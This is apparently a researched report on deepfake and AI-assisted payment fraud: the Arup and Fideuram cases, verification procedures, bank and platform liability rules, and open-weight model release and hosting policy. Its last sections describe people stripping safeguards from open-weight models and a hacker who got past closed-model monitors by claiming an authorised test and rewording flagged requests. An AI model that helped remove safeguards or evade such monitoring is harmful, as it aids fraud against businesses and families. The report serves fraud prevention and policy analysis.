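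The employer also needs to cut off access quickly. SecurityInfoWatch's *FIDO Alliance, HID Report Finds Gap Between Enterprise Confidence and Identity Security* (2026) describes a survey of 500 IT and security leaders that found persistent failures to revoke access despite widespread confidence in how organisations managed it. A firm can find such failures by revoking a test account's access and timing how long each application stays open to it.

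When an attacker takes over an account, the security team should end every active session and remove any sign-in method or device the owner does not recognise. The NCSC paper predicts that more attackers will register their own passkeys so that they can return later. The team should also revoke applications' access to the account and check for rules that forward or hide email. If the team only changes the password, the intruder could keep reading the supplier's invoices for months.

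## How can a request for money or access be checked when voices and faces can be faked?

An employer can check a request for money or access by contacting the supposed requester using contact details it already has, and by having a second person approve the request without relying on the original call or message. Recognising the caller is no longer enough, because software can imitate a familiar voice or face. Secure sign-in does not prevent this fraud either, because the deceived employee signs in properly and pays willingly.

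### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but dropped those doubts after joining a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues.

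In a Hong Kong scam, an employee of a multinational company joined a video call on which everyone else was fake. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that, according to police, the fraudsters used YouTube video and audio of the real people to make deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, adds that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so they didn't interact with the employee during it. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

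The fraud at Arup came to light when staff contacted headquarters, according to the Macao government. A call to headquarters before the first transfer, using a number from the company directory, would have stopped it. The video call could not serve as a check because the fraudsters had arranged it. If Arup had required a call to headquarters before paying any new account, the employee would have had to call five times.

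In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says the criminals did not compromise any of the firm's systems. Its security software therefore had no break-in to detect.

### Fake executives and fake lawyers

A larger fraud in February 2026 deceived the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the case, and both banks declined to comment. The chairman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller posing as a senior partner at a law firm then confirmed the request in a cloned voice.

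The chairman knew the real lawyer personally and thought the voice was his, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The story was also plausible, since the message claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly and the amount was normal for such a deal. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details. The chairman told the finance director to proceed, and Fideuram sent €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

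Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities. It recovered about €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing. The reports do not explain the remaining €6 million or so.

The message, the phone call and the emails were consistent with one another, but all came from the fraudsters. If the chairman had rung Intesa's chief executive on a number Fideuram already held, the fraud would probably have failed.

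The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in November against three people accused of running a similar scheme against many companies. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), they allegedly stole more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026 by using AI to imitate chief executives. Posing as an executive, the group would send an employee to lawyers supposedly working on a confidential deal, then impersonate the lawyers too. No court has yet tested these allegations.

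According to Brinsa's (2026) account of the indictment in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, the group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so an employee who searched for the name would find a real person. One defendant allegedly kept a scripted reply for employees who asked who else knew about the deal. The reply was that nobody else had clearance yet, which made it harder to consult a colleague.

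The indictment also describes an attempted theft of about $2.85 million at a New York investment bank. An employee was deceived into authorising a wire, but the back office stopped it. The indictment does not explain why. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same approach.

The reports do not identify the software used in any of these cases, so they are not evidence about open-weight models in particular. After the Arup fraud, Greig used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes. He did not find it very convincing, but his experiment suggests that employers cannot rely on commercial voice and video services to block fraudsters.

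### A checking procedure

These cases suggest a five-part procedure. It is based on reasoning about how the frauds worked, not on trials comparing firms with and without it.

1. **Triggers.** The firm lists the requests that always require a check. These should include a new payee, a change to a stored bank account or phone number, a payment above a set limit, and a request for confidential files or new access to a system.
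2. **Out-of-band check.** The employee ends the call and contacts the requester using details the firm held before the request arrived. Replying to the email is not enough, and neither is trusting the number on the phone's display, which a caller can fake. The employee asks the other person to state the amount and the account, because someone in a hurry may simply agree to details read out to them.
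3. **Second approval.** Someone who was not on the original call approves the request after seeing independent evidence, such as a record of the out-of-band check or a signed contract.
4. **Delay.** The first payment to a new or changed account waits for a fixed time, such as one working day. Meanwhile, the firm notifies the payee through the contact details on file. Banks can impose delays of their own, but the firm doesn't have to depend on them.
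5. **No exceptions.** The same rules apply to a request from the chief executive, however urgent it is.

A delay is useful only if someone examines the payment during it. Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after sending the money, so it might have noticed them in time if it had waited a day. At Arup, the payments continued for a week before anyone discovered the fraud.

Payment limits should apply to the total sent over a period, because a fraudster can divide a large sum into smaller transfers. At Arup, the money was sent in 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million each.

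Some real deals have to stay secret, so a firm can name two people, such as its head of legal affairs and a board member, whom staff may always consult about a confidential payment. If a caller then tells an employee that nobody else may know about a deal, the employee can recognise that this breaks the firm's rules.

### Checking a change of bank details

The email about the timber supplier's new bank account triggers a check, however convincing it is, and the furniture maker's clerk leaves the old details in place for now.

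The clerk rings the number the supplier gave when the two firms first did business, and asks for the accounts department. If the supplier has not changed banks, the fraud fails, and the supplier learns that someone may have access to its mailbox. If the clerk had emailed instead, the criminal could have replied from that mailbox.

If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk asks it to read out the new account number and compares that with the number in the email. A manager then reviews the clerk's note of the call, including the number dialled, and approves the change. The firm waits a day before paying and notifies the supplier's existing contacts of the change.

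The checks take little time for a firm of this size. If suppliers changed their bank details 30 times a year and each check took 20 minutes, the checks would take ten hours a year. A check could make a payment late, so the clerk should start it when the email arrives rather than on the day the invoice is due.

### How the procedure can fail

An attacker can change the contact details before sending new bank details. The furniture maker might receive a harmless-looking notice of the supplier's new phone number in March and the new bank details in May. A clerk who followed the procedure and rang the number on file would then reach the criminal. To prevent this, the firm has to verify a new phone number by calling the old one, and keep a dated record of previous numbers. If the number on file changed recently, the clerk can call an older one or visit the supplier.

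Employees may also be afraid to challenge a superior. At Fideuram the instruction to the finance director came from the real chairman, who believed it, so even a perfect check of the chairman's identity would not have exposed the fraud. The finance director would have needed the authority to ask where the request had started and to hold the payment until Intesa confirmed it. The World Economic Forum's *How to spot a deepfake* (2020) recommends a culture in which staff feel comfortable questioning requests that seem to come from authority. Questioning a request is easier when the check is automatic, because the employee is following a rule and not accusing anyone. Brinsa adds that the company should support an employee who holds a payment even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. Senior managers can help by accepting checks on their own requests without complaint.

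A second approval adds little if both approvers trust the same message. If each approver would miss one fraud in ten, two working independently would together miss one in a hundred. But if the second accepts the first one's word, the pair would still miss one in ten. The second approver therefore needs evidence that the requester did not supply, or needs to make a separate call.

Exceptions to these checks can become routine, especially when months of checks have found nothing wrong. For example, a supplier might need paying that afternoon while the approver is on holiday, so the clerk promises to make the call later. If nothing bad happens, the next exception is easier to make. A firm can make exceptions harder by naming deputies for approvers and setting its software to block payments to a changed account until two people have approved it. It can also count the exceptions each month.

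### Families and agreed passwords

Families face the same problem when a relative seems to be calling in distress and needs money immediately. The person who answers can hang up and ring the relative's usual number. If nobody picks up, another family member may know where the relative is. If the caller insists that nobody else must find out, that is a reason to ring someone else before sending money.

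Families can also agree on a secret code word. *AI scams* (2025), from Hong Kong's investor education body, IFEC, includes this among police tips for preventing deepfake fraud. The family should choose the word in person and avoid anything a stranger could find online, such as a pet's name. The caller has to say the word without a hint from the person who answers.

A family password is weaker protection than a call to a known number. A fraudster might trick one relative into revealing it and then use it on another, and someone in a real emergency might forget it. If a caller can't give the password, the family should call the relative back on a known number before refusing to help. If anyone says the password to a suspicious caller, the family needs a new one.

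A faked voice can fool even wealthy, experienced people. Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters imitating an Italian minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million abroad. He later got the money back.

### How well people and software recognise fakes

People identify deepfakes correctly only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025). Guessing would score 50 per cent if half the samples were fake. An employee who was right 60 per cent of the time about both real and fake calls from executives would believe four in ten of the fake calls and doubt four in ten of the real ones.

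Detection software can do much better in the laboratory, but its accuracy falls by 45 to 50 per cent on real-world deepfakes, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. A detector that was right 95 per cent of the time in the laboratory would be right only about half the time outside it. Both this figure and the one for people are rough, because they are second-hand summaries that combine different kinds of fakes, and a particular product may perform differently in late 2026.

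Detectors probably lose accuracy outside the laboratory because they learn the traces left by the programs that made their training examples, and newer programs leave different ones. Phone lines and video-meeting software also compress audio and video, which can remove some of those traces. A fraudster who has the same detector can test a recording against it and keep changing the recording until it passes.

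Simple tests during a call can expose some fakes. The Hong Kong police suggest asking the other person to turn their head and watching for anything abnormal, or asking questions to test whether they are genuine. Either test could have exposed the fake meeting at Arup, because it was prerecorded. Live deepfakes can respond, and may become harder to catch this way as the software improves. Questions about work are weak protection if the fraudster has been reading the company's email.

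Detection can still support the checking procedure. A software warning, or an employee's sense that something is odd, is a good reason to check a request that would not normally be checked. But a required check should never be skipped because there was no warning. At Fideuram, the first request came by text message and the account details by email, so a voice detector would have examined only the call in between. An employee who has never met the lawyer a caller claims to be also cannot compare their voices, and a deepfake detector cannot catch an impostor who speaks in their own voice.

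## What can banks, phone companies and online platforms stop?

Banks, phone companies and online platforms can stop some frauds even after a message has convinced its target. Fraudsters need a phone number, online account, advertisement or web domain to reach victims, and an account at a bank or crypto exchange to collect the money. Running an AI model on their own computers doesn't give them any of these. The best evidence comes from the UK, where banks have had to refund many victims of authorised payment fraud since October 2024. Losses through the country's main bank transfer system have since fallen by about a fifth, though criminals seem to have moved some of the fraud elsewhere.

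### Checks before a payment leaves

A name check compares the payee name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. If the furniture maker's clerk enters the timber supplier's name with the criminal's account number, the bank warns that the two do not match. The criminal can say in advance that the account belongs to a parent company, or open an account under a similar business name. The check also doesn't help a victim who sends money to their own account at a crypto exchange and then on to a fraudster, because the name on the first payment is correct.

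The UK's largest banking groups introduced name checks from 2020, covering about 90 per cent of transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. The evaluation compares fraud in 2023 with fraud after October 2024, so it can't measure most of any benefit from name checks introduced years earlier.

A bank can also hold a payment that looks unusual and speak to the customer. Many UK firms used to choose payments for review mainly by size, and some now also consider the customer's habits and the likely type of scam. Specialist staff then try to persuade the customer to reconsider, which they call "breaking the spell". But a fraudster who is still in contact with the victim can tell them how to answer the bank's questions.

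One firm told Frontier Economics that after it introduced holds, new detection software and clearer warnings, its fraud losses were about half what it had forecast. The forecast may have been too high, and the firm made all the changes together, so the result does not show how much the holds contributed.

Industry totals can also mislead. Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That ratio is correct only if the losses counted are the £703 million of unauthorised fraud, chiefly on cards, so it does not show what share of authorised payment fraud banks stop.

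### Accounts that receive stolen money

Criminals usually collect stolen money through a mule account, which belongs to someone who passes the money on, knowingly or not. The receiving bank may notice that a new account has received a large payment from a stranger and sent it on within minutes. It can also look for links between accounts, such as several customers signing in from the same phone.

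Before the refund rules, UK receiving banks generally paid nothing to victims and had little financial reason to look for mules. Relative to their total incoming transfers, some firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the firms with the lowest rates. After the rules made receiving banks pay half of each refund, the five firms with the highest rates cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not improve.

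Firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next, whatever they do, but this probably explains only part of such large falls. Firms also told Frontier Economics that their new liability had prompted them to invest in controls on incoming money.

Speed remains a problem because, by the time a victim reports the fraud, the money may have passed through a second mule account at another bank. Firms reported fewer measures to stop money leaving mule accounts than to stop it entering them, and sending banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims.

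### Phone calls and text messages

Caller authentication makes it harder for a caller to display a false number on the victim's phone. The phone company where the call begins adds a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller may use that number, and the receiving company checks the signature. The US standard is STIR/SHAKEN. It can expose a fraudster who displays a bank's number, but not one who rents a number legitimately. The signature can also be lost when a call crosses older equipment, and it doesn't show whether the voice is cloned.

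Text messages have a similar weakness, because a sender can display a name instead of a number. If a fraudster uses a bank's name, the phone may show the fake text in the same thread as the bank's real ones. A sender register reserves each name for the organisation that owns it, and phone companies block or label texts from anyone else using it. Singapore has a compulsory register. A fraudster can still text from an ordinary number or use an internet messaging service, such as WhatsApp in the Fideuram case.

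Some phones can also analyse a call as it happens and warn the user about a likely scam. A small AI model on the device looks for requests such as moving savings to a "safe account", and the conversation need not leave the phone. Cloning a voice well is not enough to avoid detection, because the request can trigger the warning. But the user needs a suitable phone with the feature switched on, and must believe the warning over the caller.

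As with email, most warnings about scam calls could be false. If one call in 1,000 is a scam and the detection software wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate calls, the user gets about ten false warnings for every real one.

Controls on calls and texts could still prevent a lot of harm. In 2024 UK data cited by Frontier Economics, calls and texts started 12 per cent of authorised payment frauds but accounted for 31 per cent of the money lost. Online platforms started 69 per cent of cases and accounted for 30 per cent of the money. The average loss was about six times larger when the fraud began with a call or text than when it began on an online platform. The evaluation covers payment firms' duties, so it does not measure how much phone controls reduce these losses.

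### Advertisements and fake sites

A platform can check who is paying for an advertisement before anyone sees it. Under planned EU rules, businesses that advertise financial services on very large platforms will have to show that they are authorised to offer them, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The platform can look the advertiser up in a regulator's register, which is easier than judging from the wording whether an investment offer is honest. The rule does not cover fraud in private messages, ordinary posts or sales listings, and a criminal might advertise through a hijacked account that has already passed the check.

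The host that stores a fake website's pages and the registrar that sold its domain can each take the site down. Meanwhile, browsers can warn people away from the address. These measures normally start with a report, so the first visitors are unprotected, and the fraudster can cheaply replace the domain. The lookalike domain used to send the furniture maker's email might have no website. The host would then have nothing to delete, and the registrar would have to judge the case from the email.

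### Four ways to divide the loss

The UK, Singapore, Australia and the EU give these companies different reasons to act. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| | UK reimbursement rules | Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | EU Payment Services Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since October 2024 | In force since December 2024 | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 | Council approved it in October 2026; not yet law |
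| Main fraud covered | Payments that deceived customers make to UK accounts | Payments that thieves make after phishing | Scams involving banks, phone companies or digital platforms | Thieves' payments, and some that deceived customers make |
| Who pays the victim | Sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 | The bank or phone company if it failed a duty | A company that failed its duties | The customer's bank, in set circumstances |
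| Platforms | No liability | No liability | Direct duties and penalties | Repay the bank if they ignored a report of the fraud |

The UK rules cover individuals, charities and microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff). The bank normally has to pay within five business days and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse a customer who was not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to avoid the scam. The rules don't cover payments abroad or to crypto exchanges.

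Singapore's framework covers unauthorised transactions that follow phishing, according to IMDA (2023), the country's communications regulator. Under the original proposal, the consumer bears the loss only if the bank and the phone company both met their duties (Malay Mail, 2023). *Singapore Mandates Banks and Telcos Share Responsibility for Phishing Scam Prevention* lists the banks' duties, including a 12-hour wait before high-risk activities on a newly activated security token, immediate alerts, and an emergency switch that lets customers block their own accounts.

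Australian banks, phone companies and online platforms have to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, and most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach and a right for victims to sue. Under draft rules, victims would also get automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation.

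Under planned EU rules, a bank will have to refund a consumer in full if a fraudster posed as the bank and the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Banks will also have to check payees' names on all credit transfers and cover fraud losses when the check fails, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Parliament still has to vote. Ecovis (*RegRally Insights*, 2026) expects the rules to apply about 21 months after official publication, which would be autumn 2028 at the earliest.

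How much a victim gets back depends heavily on which country's rules apply. Suppose a caller posing as a bank's fraud team persuades a woman to transfer the equivalent of £20,000 to another account in her country. Under the UK rules, she would normally get back at least £19,900. Singapore's framework would not help, because she made the payment herself. In Australia after March 2027, her compensation would depend on whether a company had failed its duties. The new EU rules would give her a full refund, but if the caller had posed as a police officer, she would normally be refunded only if the bank's fraud controls had failed.

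None of this guarantees the furniture maker a refund. With sixty staff, it is too large to be covered by the UK rules, and the EU's refund for bank impersonation covers only consumers. The firm's main protection is therefore its own call to the supplier.

### Did the UK rules reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised payment fraud sent over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for immediate bank transfers, was about 21 per cent (£73 million) lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so fewer transfers cannot explain the decline.

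Yet UK Finance, the banks' trade body, argues in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds are not stopping the fraud. It reports that authorised payment fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. But UK Finance counts claims in the year the bank closes them, while Frontier Economics counts frauds in the month the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take an average of 18 months to report them, so many of the claims counted in 2025 probably concern payments made before the refund rules began.

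Frontier's method is better for judging the rules, but to compare both periods fairly, it counted only the value of frauds that victims reported within six months. If criminals had switched to slower scams, the evaluation would have shown a fall in fraud before those victims came forward. UK Finance similarly objects that data based on transaction dates alone gives an incomplete picture.

The rules also applied to every bank at once, so there is no comparison group. Frontier Economics argues that the rules helped cause the fall, based on the pattern across firms and on interviews. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme described its new liability as "the main driver behind the investment" in fraud controls. Others said they had already planned much of the work.

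In the evaluation, the share of all losses refunded to victims rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88 per cent (£316 million) over the first 18 months, because it counts only losses within the rules' scope. The share refunded ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, though some of that gap comes from how firms record claims.

### Should the company that can prevent fraud most cheaply pay for it?

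One argument for making companies liable is that whoever can prevent a loss at the lowest cost should bear it. A bank sees millions of payments and can spread the cost of a control across all of them, whereas a customer sees one payment and may face this kind of deception once in a lifetime. If customers bear the loss, the bank saves little by installing a control, even one that costs much less than the fraud it would prevent.

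The change in receiving banks' behaviour supports this argument but does not settle which company should pay. Banks can stop a payment regardless of the channel on which the fraud began. Singapore's regulators used similar reasoning when they described financial institutions as gatekeepers and phone companies as having a supporting role, according to The Asian Banker. Platforms can act earlier, and removing one fraudulent advertisement might protect thousands of people, whereas a bank has to examine their payments one by one.

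UK banks object that they alone pay refunds although most frauds begin elsewhere. Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026), a copy of a UK Finance statement, reports that 66 per cent of cases start online and 17 per cent on phone networks. The banks have a financial interest in moving the cost to others, but a platform that earns money from fraudulent advertisements and pays none of the losses still has less reason to look for them.

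Splitting the cost of refunds between companies can weaken each one's incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose a control would cost the sending bank £60,000 a year and prevent £100,000 in refunds. The control is worth having overall, but if the sending bank splits refunds equally with the receiving bank, it saves only £50,000 and may decide not to adopt the control. Adding a platform and a phone company to the split would reduce the sending bank's saving further.

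Singapore and Australia instead make a company pay victims when it has failed in its duties. This gives the company a strong reason to meet those duties but less reason to go beyond them, and victims may have to wait while others establish who was at fault. The EU's rule for platforms has a narrower effect because it makes them liable when they fail to remove fraud that someone has reported. This encourages platforms to remove reported fraud quickly more than to search for fraud themselves.

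### Careless customers, blocked payments and higher costs

People who expect a refund might take less care. The Payment Systems Regulator found no sign that customers had become significantly less cautious, and UK firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims by value for lack of caution. That rejection rate is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless. A better reason to doubt a large effect is that only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the refund policy existed. The effect could grow as more people learn of the policy.

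False claims also appear rare. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the fraud. A few firms suspect that there are more false claims than they can prove.

Stricter checks interrupt some honest payments. Frontier Economics found more interruptions, mainly for international payments, crypto purchases and customers whom banks considered at risk. Overall use of Faster Payments kept growing, so the checks have not driven away large numbers of people. That growth does not show how many honest customers had a payment delayed or refused. Before the rules began, the regulator estimated that these interruptions would cost £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics' evaluation did not produce its own estimate.

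Banks' total refund bill stayed about the same, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Fraud prevention and administration added an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year to costs. Most firms could absorb the change in their refund costs, but at one the increase equalled 2.6 per cent of revenue. Customers may eventually bear part of the extra cost through higher fees or poorer services, but one year of data is too little to tell. Frontier found no clear evidence that the rules had driven payment firms out of the market or discouraged new ones from entering.

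Subtracting those costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, assuming the rules caused the whole fall. Frontier Economics considers the estimate conservative because fraud might have grown without the rules, partly through criminals' use of AI, but it could not measure that growth.

### Where the fraud moved

Losses to authorised payment fraud on transfers abroad from personal accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The UK refund rules do not cover these payments, and most of the people Frontier interviewed believed that criminals were changing their methods to avoid the new controls. If the rules caused the whole £39 million increase, and if scams that victims take longer to report fell as much as the others, the rules' net effect would be between a loss of £4 million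 and a gain of £8 million a year.

Fraudulent payments to crypto exchanges grew even more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. The rules are a less convincing explanation for this increase, because it began in spring 2023, before the regulator had settled them, and crypto scams were spreading anyway. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp increase in fraud between accounts at the same bank, which the mandatory scheme doesn't cover either.

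Some criminals kept using Faster Payments but took smaller amounts. The number of scam payments over Faster Payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, with most of the rise in low-value frauds such as fake sales. Some evidence suggests that fraudsters also asked victims for several small payments instead of one large one, which can keep each payment below the bank's review limit.

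The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026. The regulator also plans to publish figures at the end of the year on which platforms fraudsters use to reach their victims.

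## What can model developers, model hosts and governments still do?

Model developers, model hosts and governments can do little to stop criminals from writing phishing messages with AI, because suitable open-weight models are already public and can't be recalled. They have more influence over future, stronger models and over people who want a ready-made tool. Developers can test a new model before publishing its weights, websites that host models can remove versions that don't refuse harmful requests, and companies that run models for customers can watch for fraud. Recent policy has concentrated on hacking, where delaying attackers by a few months helps more than it does with social engineering.

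### The gap between open-weight and closed models

In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

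AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

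The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model gets better at finding software flaws, software makers can use it to repair them before criminals have an open-weight model that can find the same flaws. Even four months could help, because a repaired flaw is no longer useful to an attacker.

This helps little against phishing. The local models in the Braunschweig experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Z.ai's latest model, and one in ten recipients clicked on their messages. Criminals therefore don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Defenders also have no flaw to fix, because a business must keep reading emails from its suppliers.

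The lag might matter more for harder kinds of deception, such as a long phone call where the model has to improvise. A firm could use the extra months to introduce out-of-band checks before such calls became cheap. But those checks don't require an advanced model, so the firm has no reason to wait for one.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access to a model before releasing it more widely. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026 without publishing the weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than Z.ai expected. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2.

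During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after two weeks of additional safety evaluation. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That requirement would not apply to a small fraud group.

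Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. About six weeks later, Hugging Face took down a version that had no safeguards and that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also reports that Anthropic removed the model's safety restrictions in September and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The extra evaluation therefore did not produce safeguards that could withstand attempts to remove them.

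The delay may still have helped defenders find flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, but that total covers several models and does not show how much the two-week delay helped.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a more lasting form of staged access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they require organisations to register before using the closed models that are best at exploiting software flaws. If a registered organisation misuses such a model, the developer can withdraw access, which Z.ai can no longer do with GLM-5.3.

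A developer of open-weight models could use a delay before release to try to remove its own safeguards, publish how much effort that took, and measure what the altered model could do. Since few safeguards survive tampering, the decision to release would depend mainly on what the altered model could do. A developer might reasonably withhold a model that could break into well-protected networks once its refusals were gone. The ability to write a convincing email about an invoice would be a poor reason to withhold a model, because many public models can already do this.

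Governments could require such tests and ask specialists in fraud or terrorism to design them. A specialist in payment fraud, for example, might test whether a model can keep a false story consistent while a clerk questions it over a week. Defenders would learn more from this than from a count of refused requests.

### What model hosts allow

As quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy forbids material designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and material that attempts to generate malicious code. It is less clear whether these rules cover a general-purpose model modified only to remove its refusals. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for an attack.

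In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In October, the company took down a model that was openly marketed for attacks, but it left up others with similar descriptions, including some from the same creator. It did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why.

If Hugging Face judges models mainly by their descriptions, a creator can avoid removal by writing a blander description. GitHub, which hosts software, uses an approach that is harder to evade. When it enforces its rules against AI tools for sexual abuse or extremist propaganda, it considers a project's marketing together with other evidence, such as its configuration. But a model altered to answer every request may contain nothing specific to fraud, so a reviewer who looked beyond its description would have little to find.

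*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes AI systems as especially difficult to moderate because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. A host can decide whether a photograph breaks a rule by looking at it, but has to test a model to see what it produces. Even after testing, the host cannot tell whether the next person to download the model will use it to commit fraud or to write a novel.

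The main argument for removing altered models is that it makes misuse less convenient. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone creates obvious risks. A casual offender might not bother to alter a model, or might not know it was possible. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that some criminal AI services run on uncensored models, so removal could also inconvenience their sellers.

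One argument against removing models is that copies reappear elsewhere. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models for generating images of real people after pressure from payment processors, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Another is that removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

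Models that refuse less have legitimate uses too. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026, leading US models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A firm that writes phishing exercises for its clients could face similar refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the software merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

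If hosts removed models marketed for fraud, honest users would probably lose little, since they can use models that aren't marketed that way. Banning all altered models would affect many more honest users. As a compromise, hosts could require a verified account to download an altered model, which would discourage some casual offenders and leave a record for investigators. Nobody has measured how much fraud either policy would prevent.

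### Companies that rent out running models

The largest open-weight models do not fit on ordinary computers. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes. Many people will therefore find it easier to pay a company that already runs the model and can monitor its use. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

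Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted operations that misused its closed models between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fell into seven areas of harm, including scams and fraud. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. A company renting out an open-weight model could do the same.

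Checks on customers can supply context that a single request lacks. If a new customer starts 300 conversations a day and most of them end by asking someone to pay into a new bank account, the rental company could pause the customer's access and ask what the business does. A debt collector could produce its registration and client contracts, while a fraud group would have to forge them or leave. The company could also set low usage limits for new customers and ask for more information from anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests.

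Monitoring only requests can miss a lot of misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker said the work was an authorised security test, and reworded the few requests that the models flagged. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without more context. Asking for proof of the client's permission might have provided that context.

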